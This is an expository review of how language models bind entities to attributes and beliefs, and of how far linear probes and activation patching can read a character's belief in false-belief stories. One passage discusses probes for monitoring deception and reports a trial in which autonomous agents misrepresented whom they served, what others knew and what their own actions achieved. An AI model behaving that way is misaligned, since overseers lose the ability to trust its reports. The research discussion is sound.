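# Variable binding and the reliability of probes for agent-specific beliefs in language models

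## What does it mean to read a character's belief from a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. As it processes a story, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which researchers can record. Several groups have trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these activations what a character in the story believes. When the probe predicts well, they conclude that the model represents the character's belief. Good predictions alone don't establish this, because the model must also link the belief to the right character and the right object. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists call this linking *variable binding*. It requires representing which property, place or belief goes with which entity, in addition to representing that each was mentioned.

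In a simple example, a language model reads a story in which Anna puts a ball in a box and leaves, and Ben then moves it to a basket. Someone asks the model where Anna, Ben or the omniscient narrator would say the ball is. The correct answers are the box, the basket and the basket, respectively.

### Why Anna has to be wrong

The story is a version of the *false-belief task*, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in 1983. In the original, as retold in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a boy called Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the blue cupboard. While he is at the playground, his mother moves it to the green one. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it when he came home. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six did, as did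 86% of those aged six to nine.

A false-belief test works only if the character is mistaken. If Anna stays in the room and watches Ben move the ball to the basket, she knows where it is, and a reader who ignores her beliefs and just reports the ball's location gets every question right. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks for language models, accordingly describes the false-belief task as separating one's own true belief from someone else's false one.

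| What happens | Anna says | Ben says | Narrator says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna puts the ball in the box and leaves. Ben moves it to the basket. | box | basket | basket |
| The same, but Anna stays and watches. | basket | basket | basket |
| Ben puts the ball in the box and leaves. Anna moves it to the basket. | basket | box | basket |

In the original story, Ben and the narrator agree about where the ball is, so a probe that seems to read Ben's belief might just be reading the ball's location. The story can test whether a probe separates Anna's belief from the facts, but the same test for Ben requires a story in which he is the one who is wrong.

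Researchers have given language models many of these tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski, who had an assistant ignorant of the hypothesis write forty new tasks so that the model could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The same survey describes a reply by Tomer Ullman, who altered a classic task in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the character. Those models are now old, and today's best ones match people on many such tests, according to van Duijn and colleagues, who nonetheless attribute much of the early success to test items leaking into the training data and to quirks of format. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing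 over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) notes that it remains contested whether any of this amounts to a "theory of mind", the ability to track what others think and want. A model can reach a right answer in too many different ways for the answer to settle this, which is the main reason to examine its activations.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses control items alongside stories like Anna's. In one, someone printed a bus schedule last month, yesterday the agency moved a departure an hour later, and the question is what time the printed schedule gives. The schedule is out of date, as Anna's belief is, but nobody in the item believes anything. A model could represent both cases in the same way, and "belief" would then overstate what it represents.

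### What there is to read

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector. It adds something to it. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as

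hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is whatever that layer computes. The vector at the top is therefore the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added along the way. This running total is the *residual stream*. An early layer can write something into it that a much later layer picks up.

The formula leaves out the other tokens. Their information comes in through *attention*, the part of a layer that carries information from one position to another. For each token, attention computes weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mixture of what they hold. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. In models that write from left to right, attention reaches only backwards, so the activations at the word "Anna" in the opening sentence cannot contain anything about Ben's move, which comes later in the text. The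 difference between Anna's view and the facts can only show up at later tokens. A natural place to look for it is the *query position*, the last token of the question or of an unfinished sentence such as "Anna thinks the ball is in the", where the model must produce its answer.

### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a position and runs the model on, say, a thousand stories, in half of which Anna believes "box" and in half "basket". Each story yields one activation vector x and one label. A *linear* probe computes

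p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, so that p serves as the probability of "box". Training adjusts only w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p is high for the box stories and low for the basket stories. The probe is then tested on stories that were not used in training. With balanced labels, guessing gets half of them right.

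*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies this method to a model that processes both video and text. It fits a separate probe to each attention head (one of several attention operations that a layer runs in parallel), using one set of labels for the view of the main character, the *protagonist*, and another for the *oracle*, who sees the whole story. Both sets of labels are paired with the same activations. Zhu and colleagues' 2024 probes for characters' beliefs in text follow the same pattern.

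A linear probe's high accuracy shows that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the label, but not that the model uses that sum. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the "causal gap". They add that a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the task itself, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe's ability rather than the model's. Keeping the probe linear reduces this second risk but does not close the causal gap.

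For that one needs an *intervention*: change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. The usual form is activation patching. Run the model on the story in which Anna leaves, then on the one in which she stays. From the first run take the activation at one layer and position, put it in the same place in the second run, and look at the answer. The size of the effect is

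(P_patched − P_second) / (P_first − P_second)

where each P is the probability of "box". Suppose that probability is 0.9 when Anna leaves, 0.1 when she stays, and 0.7 when she stays but the model gets the patch. The effect is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A single patch has restored three quarters of the difference, which is good evidence that something at that spot bears on the answer. Whether that something is Anna's belief is a further matter, since the two stories differ in other ways too.

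An intervention can modify a vector instead of replacing it with a copy of another. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses prompts that list two entities, each with an attribute, and then ask about one of them. At the query position, the experimenters subtract the average activation for questions about the first entity and add the average for questions about the second. The intervention succeeds if the model switches to the other entity's attribute. The experimenters compute the averages on half of the entities and test on the other half, so the effect can't depend on particular words.

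Probes and interventions are most informative when used together. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The researchers could use probes to determine from the network's activations whether there was a black tile on a given square. When they altered the activations so that the probe would read "white" there, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers, a philosopher, describes the difference between probing and intervening in terms of *information* and *use*. A state carries information about whatever it correlates with, and its use is what it causes. Theories of what a mental state represents increasingly appeal to both.

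### Who goes with what

The top and bottom rows of the table contain exactly the same words, but Anna and Ben have swapped places and therefore beliefs. A record that notes only that Anna, Ben, a ball, a box and a basket occur is therefore identical for both stories. If we gave each of the five its own vector and added the vectors up, the two sums would be equal, and no probe could recover from the sum who believes what.

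Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) describe the same problem in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If a network's units for red, green, apple and pear are all active, their activity doesn't show which of the two fruits is the red one. They trace this observation to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. Christoph von der Malsburg, who studied the problem in neuroscience, named it the "superposition catastrophe". One early proposal was that the brain marks the features of one object by having their neurons fire in synchrony. Anne Treisman proposed that, in human vision, attention selects one location at a time and combines the features found there. Without that step, people see *illusory conjunctions*; *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of someone who looks at a red circle and a blue square but sees their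 colours swapped. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued more generally in 1988 that thinking needs symbol-like parts that can recombine. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, had to find a way to provide such parts.

Paul Smolensky's 1990 proposal shows that vectors can do it. Instead of adding Anna's vector to the box's vector, multiply every number in the one by every number in the other, which gives a grid of products (the outer product, written ⊗). Do the same for Ben and the basket, and add the grids:

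M = Anna ⊗ box + Ben ⊗ basket

If the vectors for Anna and Ben have length one and are at right angles, multiplying M by Anna's vector cancels Ben's part and leaves the vector for the box. Swapping the characters changes M, so M now depends on who is paired with what.

We can measure how much information a representation holds about pairings. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) separates a *feature code*, which lists the features present, from an *object code*, which lists the combinations present. Binding information is the information a representation carries about the combinations once the features are known. In the example of Anna and Ben, the two pairings of names with containers are equally likely, so the binding information is exactly one bit. A probe can detect every name and every container perfectly without recovering any of that bit.

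Their experiments suggest that this is a real danger for probes. They showed an image model pictures of eighteen coloured shapes and tried to read the contents from the single vector that summarises the whole picture. Linear probes removed about 70% of the errors that blind guessing makes about which colours and shapes were present. They recovered only 0.8% of the binding information beyond those features, meaning information about which colour went with which shape. A larger, non-linear probe recovered 42% from the same vector, and a probe given the vectors for every patch of the image recovered 94%. The linear probes therefore missed binding information that the model held elsewhere, though these are vision models and the figures may not carry over to stories.

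A language model has an advantage over a single sum of vectors because each token has its own vector, so "Anna" and "box" do not have to share one. But the vector at the query position must favour the right place for the right person, so the model needs a way to tell which earlier tokens belong together. According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), recent work has found that language models use symbol-like indices that do not depend on the content they mark. Much of the literature calls these indices binding IDs.

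### Three answer keys

Suppose a probe for Anna's belief is right 95% of the time. "Right" could be defined by any of three standards, and papers do not always distinguish them.

The *story label* is what a reader should say Anna believes, given the text. The *attributed belief* is what the model represents Anna as believing. The *spoken answer* is what the model outputs when asked. For an easy story and a good model, all three are "box", so distinguishing them can seem unnecessary.

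When the model makes a mistake, the belief it attributes to a character can differ from the story label or from the model's answer. If it confuses the two characters and represents Anna as the one who moved the ball, it attributes the belief "basket" to her and will probably answer "basket" too. A probe that faithfully reads the model should also give "basket", but it will be marked wrong against the story label. A probe that gives "box" will be marked right, even though the model does not attribute that belief to Anna. The model might instead represent Anna's belief correctly but answer "basket" because the wording of the question pushes it towards the ball's actual location. The faithful probe then gives "box" and disagrees with the answer. Since a probe can give "box" while the model answers "basket" in both cases, they are hard to tell apart from that disagreement alone.

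Researchers mostly use the story label because whoever writes the story knows the answer. They have to infer the attributed belief from activations, interventions and behaviour taken together. The attributed belief depends on how the model represents Anna and doesn't require the model itself to believe anything. Chalmers points out that even a thermostat has representations in a thin sense. If a model rarely errs, the story label is a good stand-in for the attributed belief on average. But it is a bad stand-in when the two differ, and those cases would show which of them the probe follows.

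A belief probe's output may match the story label because the probe reads the belief that the model attributes to the character, or for some other reason that happens to give the same answer. A probe that reads the attributed belief should continue to do so when the model binds a belief to the wrong person, and when the names, characters, order of events or depth of nesting change.

This question matters most to people who want to monitor models. Chalmers argues that safety researchers need to know a system's beliefs and goals, and that a list of its active concepts isn't enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system believes a dangerous outcome has happened or aims to bring it about. Researchers should also ask who holds the belief. "The invoice is paid" may be what the model believes,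 what a customer believes, or what a fraudster wants the customer to believe. Someone monitoring for deception looks for cases where the model represents one thing as true and represents the user as believing another. A probe that confuses the user's belief with what the model represents as true will miss such cases or report false ones.

Models are already used in settings where it matters whose belief a probe has read. Van Duijn and colleagues report a trial by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with autonomous agents that had email, chat and control of a computer. The agents systematically misrepresented whom they served, what others knew and what their own actions had achieved. If such an agent were handling an email thread with five people in it, an overseer would learn little from a probe that showed only that somebody believes the invoice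 is paid. The overseer also couldn't check that reading against a label, as researchers can with a test story.

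## How do language models tie a property to the right entity?

Researchers have mostly used texts simpler than false-belief stories to study how a language model links "Anna" to "box" and not to "basket". Examples include lists of people and the countries they live in, or of objects and the boxes that hold them, in which nothing moves and nobody is mistaken.

### A tag on both halves of a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used a text in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To answer which city Bob lives in, the model has to link Bob to Thailand and then recall that its capital is Bangkok.

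They propose that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, the *binding ID*. The activation at "Alice" contains one part for the name and another for tag 0, and the activation at "France" contains a part for the country and the matching tag 0. Bob and Thailand get tag 1. When the question names Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches Bob's. If the parts combine by addition, the activations for entity e and attribute a in pair k are

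Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f is the word part and b is the tag. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, provided that the model treats them as a match.

Feng and Steinhardt also claim that only the country and the tag in the activation at "Thailand" affect the model's answer. Attention could have copied Bob's name there too, since "Bob" comes earlier in the text, but on their account the answer would not depend on that copy.

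If they are right, it should be possible to swap activations between texts, a property they call *factorizability*. They ran LLaMA-30B on a second text about other people and countries, then replaced the activations at "France", at every layer, with those at the second text's first country. They held the activations at later tokens fixed. When asked about Alice, the model gave the new country's capital, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. When they also replaced the activations at "Alice" with those at the second text's first person, the model answered correctly about the new person and gave all the candidate cities roughly equal probabilities when asked about Alice.

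Feng and Steinhardt's other prediction, *position independence*, is that the model matches tags rather than positions in the text. LLaMA uses a token's position only when attention compares two tokens, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without changing its contents. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the activations for Alice and Bob past each other until the two had swapped positions. The model's answers barely changed, whereas they should have swapped if it matched by position. Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about. Because this shift doesn't depend on which person is paired with which country, they treat it as a bias and correct for it in scoring.

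A more direct test changes the tags but not the words. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted activations in the first pair from those in the second and averaged the difference over 500 texts. The contribution of the particular words averages out, which leaves b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags, so that the model puts Alice in Bangkok. The table gives the share of answers that still fitted the original text.

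| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| the countries' | 0% | 3% |
| the people's | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of tags alone reversed nearly every answer. Swapping both sets matched the tags again and restored accuracy, so the single swaps can't have worked simply by damaging the activations. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

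The same tags work across different kinds of text. In a version of the task with three pairs, where guessing is right a third of the time, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones computed from other text. Tags from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80% accuracy and tags from text about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 31% for random vectors. Every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families behaved this way, and the larger ones did so more consistently.

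Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception, which they call *direct binding*. A multiple-choice prompt listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review, and a fine-tuned model had to answer with the right letter. Copying the activations from the ends of the words "Negative" and "Positive" into a prompt with the letters swapped was almost enough to change the model's choice. The words were the same in both prompts, so those activations must have held information about the letters, not just a tag.

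### What the tag counts

These experiments don't show what distinguishes one tag from the next. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that it is the order of mention. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, asked about one of the boxes, and recorded the activation at that box's letter in the question. To these activations they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction sorted the boxes by the order in which the text had mentioned them, regardless of their letters and contents. A box's position along this direction is its *ordering ID*.

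In one example, the list puts coffee in Box Z, then a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat, each in its own box. The model completes "Box Z contains the" with "coffee". Moving the activation at "Z" one step along the ordering direction changed the answer to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps still gave "map", four gave "string", five "watch" and six "meat". "Coat" never came up because each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a fixed step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. Across a thousand such texts, the object that gained most was roughly the one whose place matched the number of steps.

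A box that comes later in the order is normally also further into the text. To separate order from position, Dai and colleagues put filler of varying length before the list, which moved every box further into the text without changing the order. The boxes' values on the ordering direction hardly correlated with the length of the filler. These findings don't contradict position independence, because Feng and Steinhardt moved activations that the model had already computed and tagged. The order of the pairs in the text may well determine which tag each pair gets, and the tag then stays with the activation wherever an experimenter moves it.

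Dai and colleagues also rewrote their texts to mention an apple and Box E separately, without suggesting that the box held the apple. The ordering IDs of the apple and the box still agreed almost as well as before. So the ordering ID mainly records that the apple was the first object and E the first box. This can substitute for a record of which object is in which box as long as the text introduces objects and boxes in the same order. When lists put several objects in one box, the IDs agreed less closely, though an object still tended to lie nearer to its own box than to the others along the ordering direction.

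The models that Zhou (2026) tested in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* count facts rather than names. Zhou used lists in which, for example, Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, so Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou took the activation at the last token of a question about Carol and compared it with averages from other lists. In versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with four to eight billion parameters, the activation was closer to the average for questions about a second fact than to the average for questions about a third fact in at least 96% of such cases.

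Zhou's hypothesis is that the activation h at the end of a question q about a text C has the form

h(C, q) = c(C) + a(p) + ε

where c(C) depends on the text, p is the place in the list of the fact that answers the question, and ε is a small error. The term a(p) is an address that all texts share. If so, one can compute a(2) − a(1) from some lists, add it to a question about the first fact of a quite different list, and get the second fact of *that* list as the answer. With four facts and new names and foods, edits of this kind produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Random vectors almost never did. Putting in the activation from the actual question about the intended fact succeeded 92% to 97% of the time, so in Llama the shared address accounts for well under half of what such an activation can do.

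### When the list gets long

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested models on lists of up to twenty groups and found that models cannot rely on order alone. The paper distinguishes three mechanisms for retrieving an answer. Suppose Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and a model is asked what Tim loves. The *positional* mechanism finds that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves that group's food or drink. The *lexical* mechanism retrieves whatever goes with the name "Tim". The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight to the token "tea".

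The pointer is needed to answer who loves tea. "Tim" comes before "tea" and attention only covers earlier tokens, so the activation at "Tim" can't record that he goes with tea. But the activation at "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim", which the model can retrieve when tea appears in the question.

Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asked what Ann loves. They took the activation at the last token of this question and inserted it into the model's run on the original text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If the activation carries "second group", the answer should be "jam", because the second group in the original text is Joe and jam. If it carries Ann's name, the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the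 answer should be "pie". If it carries nothing relevant, the answer stays "tea".

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the activation already contained the answer rather than a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which appears nowhere in the original. The model did not answer "cod" at the layer in question, but it did one layer later. The earlier activation must therefore have held a pointer, with nothing in the original text for it to point to.

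In lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism decided the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining errors fell on groups close to the right position, as if the model had located the group only approximately. In the middle, the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the question asked for the last item in a group, and mainly on the reflexive one when it asked for the first. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the two models tested at every length from three groups to twenty, the positional mechanism became weaker in the middle as the list got longer.

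When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the model relied less on the lexical mechanism and slightly more on position. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

They summed up the mixture in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

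i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that varies with the place in the list, and 1{…} is one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. The weights w are fitted to the model's outputs, and w_lex and w_ref also vary with the place in the list. For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule that puts all the probability on group i_P scored 0.44, below the roughly 0.5 scored by spreading it evenly.

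That comparison slightly understates the role of position. Much of the failure comes from assuming that the positional signal is sharp, since modeling it as a bell curve, without the other signals, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The 0.95 is also an average fit to runs in which the experimenters had made the three signals disagree. When they made position agree with whichever other signal was strongest for the question, the model consistently gave the right answer.

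Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture using a different method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. An attention head computes how strongly one token should draw on another by multiplying the first token's "query" vector with the second token's "key" vector. In lists of nine objects and boxes, they found that two or three dimensions of these vectors carried the order of mention and nine or ten carried the identity of the object. Swapping either component between the right box and a wrong one moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Their method finds only what the experimenter specifies in advance, and they did not look for pointers.

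The spacing of Zhou's addresses may explain why the middle of a list is weak. In lists of up to eight facts, the addresses form a chain in which later ones lie increasingly close together. Edits selected a fact less often the nearer its address lay to its neighbour. In Qwen, edits aimed at the first fact worked 82% to 95% of the time. Success fell towards the middle and, in most lists, rose slightly at the last fact.

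### More than one property per entity

Most of these lists contain one fact about each person. A story about Anna may include her birthplace, current home and job, so a single number for "Anna's fact" would be ambiguous. Feng and Steinhardt did test facts with three terms, such as Carol from Italy liking arts, and swapping tags reversed nearly all the answers. But they held one of the three terms constant in each test text, so the other two were enough to identify the fact.

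Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, study the harder case. One of their texts says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They number the entities and the relations in the order in which they appear, so Berlin belongs to entity 2 and relation 2. They used a form of regression to find the few directions in the activations at the attributes ("Berlin", "Perm") that best predict the two numbers. When they plotted the activations along the top two directions, the points formed a grid, with entities along one side and relations along the other. They call each position in the grid a *cell*.

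They then asked questions of the form "as Sean is to Perm, Jose is to what?" The model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose", and retrieve the answer from the cell where they meet. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the activations within the grid made the model much less accurate, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

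A relation's number could reflect only its position among the facts about a person. To test this, Dai and colleagues left the facts about the first entity unchanged and deleted or reordered facts about the second and third. "Lives in" could then come first for Jose but second for Sean. The grid was still present, and directions learned from the altered texts predicted the original numbers in the unaltered ones, and vice versa, with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect prediction. In thirteen further patterns, where different entities took part in different relations, the R² was about 0.95.

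The grid was less stable across subjects. Directions learned from texts about one subject, such as cities, sometimes predicted the numbers poorly in texts about another, such as occupations. Prediction improved once Dai and colleagues shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects, so the grid seems to keep its shape but change its location. A probe could therefore fail on a new subject even though the model binds in the same way. Relations with similar meanings also lay close together, so the coordinates reflect meaning as well as counting.

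### How the tags arise in training

Nobody programs a language model to tag pairs, and a network can sometimes do well without tags. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small networks on sequences of arbitrary tokens, equivalent to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". It tested for tags with the intervention described earlier, exchanging averages at the query position for entities that had not contributed to those averages. After varied training, the exchange always switched the answer to the other entity's attribute. The switch rate fell to 44% when each token had served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens.

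The networks needed varied data but not attention, since a plain network that received all the tokens at once also reached 100%.

A related task in the same study shows that correct answers are weak evidence of how a network reached them. The network saw an example of the form ABA or ABB and had to complete a new sequence by the same pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it completed more than 95% of new sequences correctly, yet swapping its representations of the two roles changed the answer only 5% of the time. It had learned a solution based on the statistics of particular tokens. When the network was trained on ten patterns instead of two, the swap changed the answer 95% of the time. Training much longer on the original two patterns also raised this rate.

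Zhou looked for a similar change in OLMo-2-7B, a language model whose developers have published copies from different stages of training. The test compares two texts that state the same two facts in opposite orders. When the question switches from Alice to Bob, the activation should change in the same direction in both texts if the model identifies people by name, and in opposite directions if it identifies them by order. After five billion tokens of training, the two changes were nearly identical. By 42 billion tokens, they pointed in largely opposite directions, though the model still answered only half the questions correctly, so an order code can evidently form before the model can use it reliably.

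### Where the accounts disagree

The studies use different models and texts, and they examine different points on the path from the text to the answer.

| Study | Main models | Texts | Where the experimenters looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | LLaMA and Pythia | two or three pairs | entities and attributes in the text |
| Dai and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B | seven pairs | the entity named in the question |
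| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | three to twenty groups | mainly the last token |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B | nine pairs | attention from the last token to the boxes |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B | several facts about each entity | mainly attributes in the text |
| Zhou | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B | two to eight facts | the last token |
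| *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* | small networks trained for the study | two pairs of arbitrary tokens | the last token |

The two accounts disagree most about what the activation at an attribute contains. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, it contains only the attribute and a tag. They transplanted countries from a text about other people, so any record of a partner's name in them was wrong, and the model still assigned the new country to Alice. The lexical mechanism requires the activation to record the partner's identity too, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues exchanged this information between attributes, the answers changed accordingly. Both results can be right, because Feng and Steinhardt used only two pairs, and with so few the positional signal is strong enough to determine the answer by itself. A story about Anna, Ben and two containers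 also has few enough pairs for this to hold, but a long email thread may not.

Zhou also seems to disagree with Gur-Arieh and colleagues about the last token. Zhou finds that its activation reflects the order of the queried fact and very little of the person's name, whereas the lexical mechanism depends on the name. Part of the difference comes from Zhou's method, which averages over lists with different names, removing whatever is specific to a name, and uses short lists, where the name matters least. Zhou accepts that models use the other mechanisms on long lists.

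Whether binding IDs and ordering IDs are different things is less clear. In a list of pairs, the second pair has the second tag on either account. The emergence study uses the term "binding ID", but its ID is the average activation for questions about the first or the second pair, which makes it an order tag. An experiment in the study confirmed this. Reversing the order of the pairs leaves the right answer unchanged, but copying the output of certain attention heads from one order to the other made the model answer with the attribute at the old position, which was wrong.

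The experimenters looked in different places, which matters for anyone building a probe. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the entity in the question and the token after it, accuracy dropped from 98% to 8%, so the information about where to look reaches the last token through that entity. According to Zhou, as the layers progress, the last token carries first the person's name, then the address of the fact, and finally the content of the answer. In Gemma, the switch from address to content is abrupt, with edits to the address succeeding 44% of the time at one layer and never at the next. A probe trained on the earlier layer might read "second fact" where one trained on the later layer reads "basket".

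None of these accounts yet covers the case of Anna and Ben. Each assumes that an object has one location, so a tag linking the ball to the basket is enough. In the false-belief story, the ball has two locations, one where Anna thinks it is and another where everybody else thinks it is.

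## How do models keep one character's belief apart from another's and from the facts?

The ball has two locations in the false-belief story, so to find the right answer a model has to look up the ball together with a person, or with something that separates beliefs from facts. Researchers have found evidence of both methods, though in different stories and different models.

### Two drinks in a restaurant

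*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of stories called CausalToM. In one of them, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer". Instructions before the story state that characters have beliefs only about what they did themselves or could observe, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown". So if Bob can't see what Carla does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

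The CausalToM dataset provides new stories because the experiments require pairs that differ in a single detail. Stories from an existing benchmark can be hard to edit this way. In one, opening a gate releases floodwater, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. In CausalToM, experimenters can swap characters, objects and contents independently, choosing from 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents. Three templates state who can see whom, and one omits this information.

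The main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answered 95% of questions correctly when the story left out who could see whom and 92% when the story stated it. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest model, scored 88% and 97%, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 96% and 91%. Most smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% and 31%. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly, so the results describe how the model works when it succeeds.

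### Looking back twice

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a *lookback*, in which it copies a tag to two places. One copy, the *address*, stays at an earlier token beside information that may be useful later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the later token where the information is needed. Attention then finds the address in the text that matches the pointer and brings its payload to the later token.

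The tags are the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found using lists of boxes. They record the order in which things are mentioned, so Bob is tagged as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first state. By the middle layers, the model has gathered all three tags at the token "beer" and the corresponding tags for Carla's drink at "coffee".

| Token | Character tag | Object tag | State tag |
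|---|---|---|---|
| beer | first (Bob) | first (bottle) | first |
| coffee | second (Carla) | second (cup) | second |

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the last token, where they form a pointer. In the *binding lookback*, this pointer matches the character and object tags at "coffee", and attention fetches the state tag from there. The last token now holds the tag "second state" but not yet the word "coffee". In the *answer lookback*, the state tag becomes a new pointer that matches the state tag at "coffee", and attention fetches the word itself.

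The model can't prepare the answer in advance because, as Prakash and colleagues point out, it processes the story before it reaches the question. Storing addresses beside information is an efficient way to be ready for any question. This explains why a model would use lookbacks, but not why it needs two here.

### Testing each step

In the most telling experiment, the researchers copied the activation at the last token from the model's run on another story into its run on the original, one layer at a time. The original question is about Carla's cup, and the answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla and her cup come first, and she fills the cup with tea. If the copied activation contains the word "tea", the model should give that answer. If it contains only the tag "first state", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both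 questions.

When they copied the activation at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So the last token first carries a tag and then a word, and the answer lookback happens between layers 52 and 56.

To find the tags at the drinks, the researchers reversed the order of the two actions, so that Carla fills her cup before Bob fills his bottle. "Coffee" then has the first tags and "beer" the second. They copied the activations at each drink to the same word in the original story. This changed only the words' tags, not their positions, and the model switched its answer from "coffee" to "beer".

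The account also predicts when swapping tags should leave the answer unchanged. The model copies the tags at the names and containers to the drinks, where they serve as an address, and to the question, where they serve as a pointer. If experimenters swap the tags at their source, the pointer and the address change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same. If they also hold the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changes and the answer should switch. Both predictions held. Similarly, in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, swapping the tags of people and countries together restored the right answers.

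| Where the researchers intervened | Layers | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| names and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | the other drink in the story |
| the two drinks | 33–38 | the other drink in the story |
| last token | 34–52 | the original story's drink at the copied place in the order |
| last token | after 56 | the drink from the other story |

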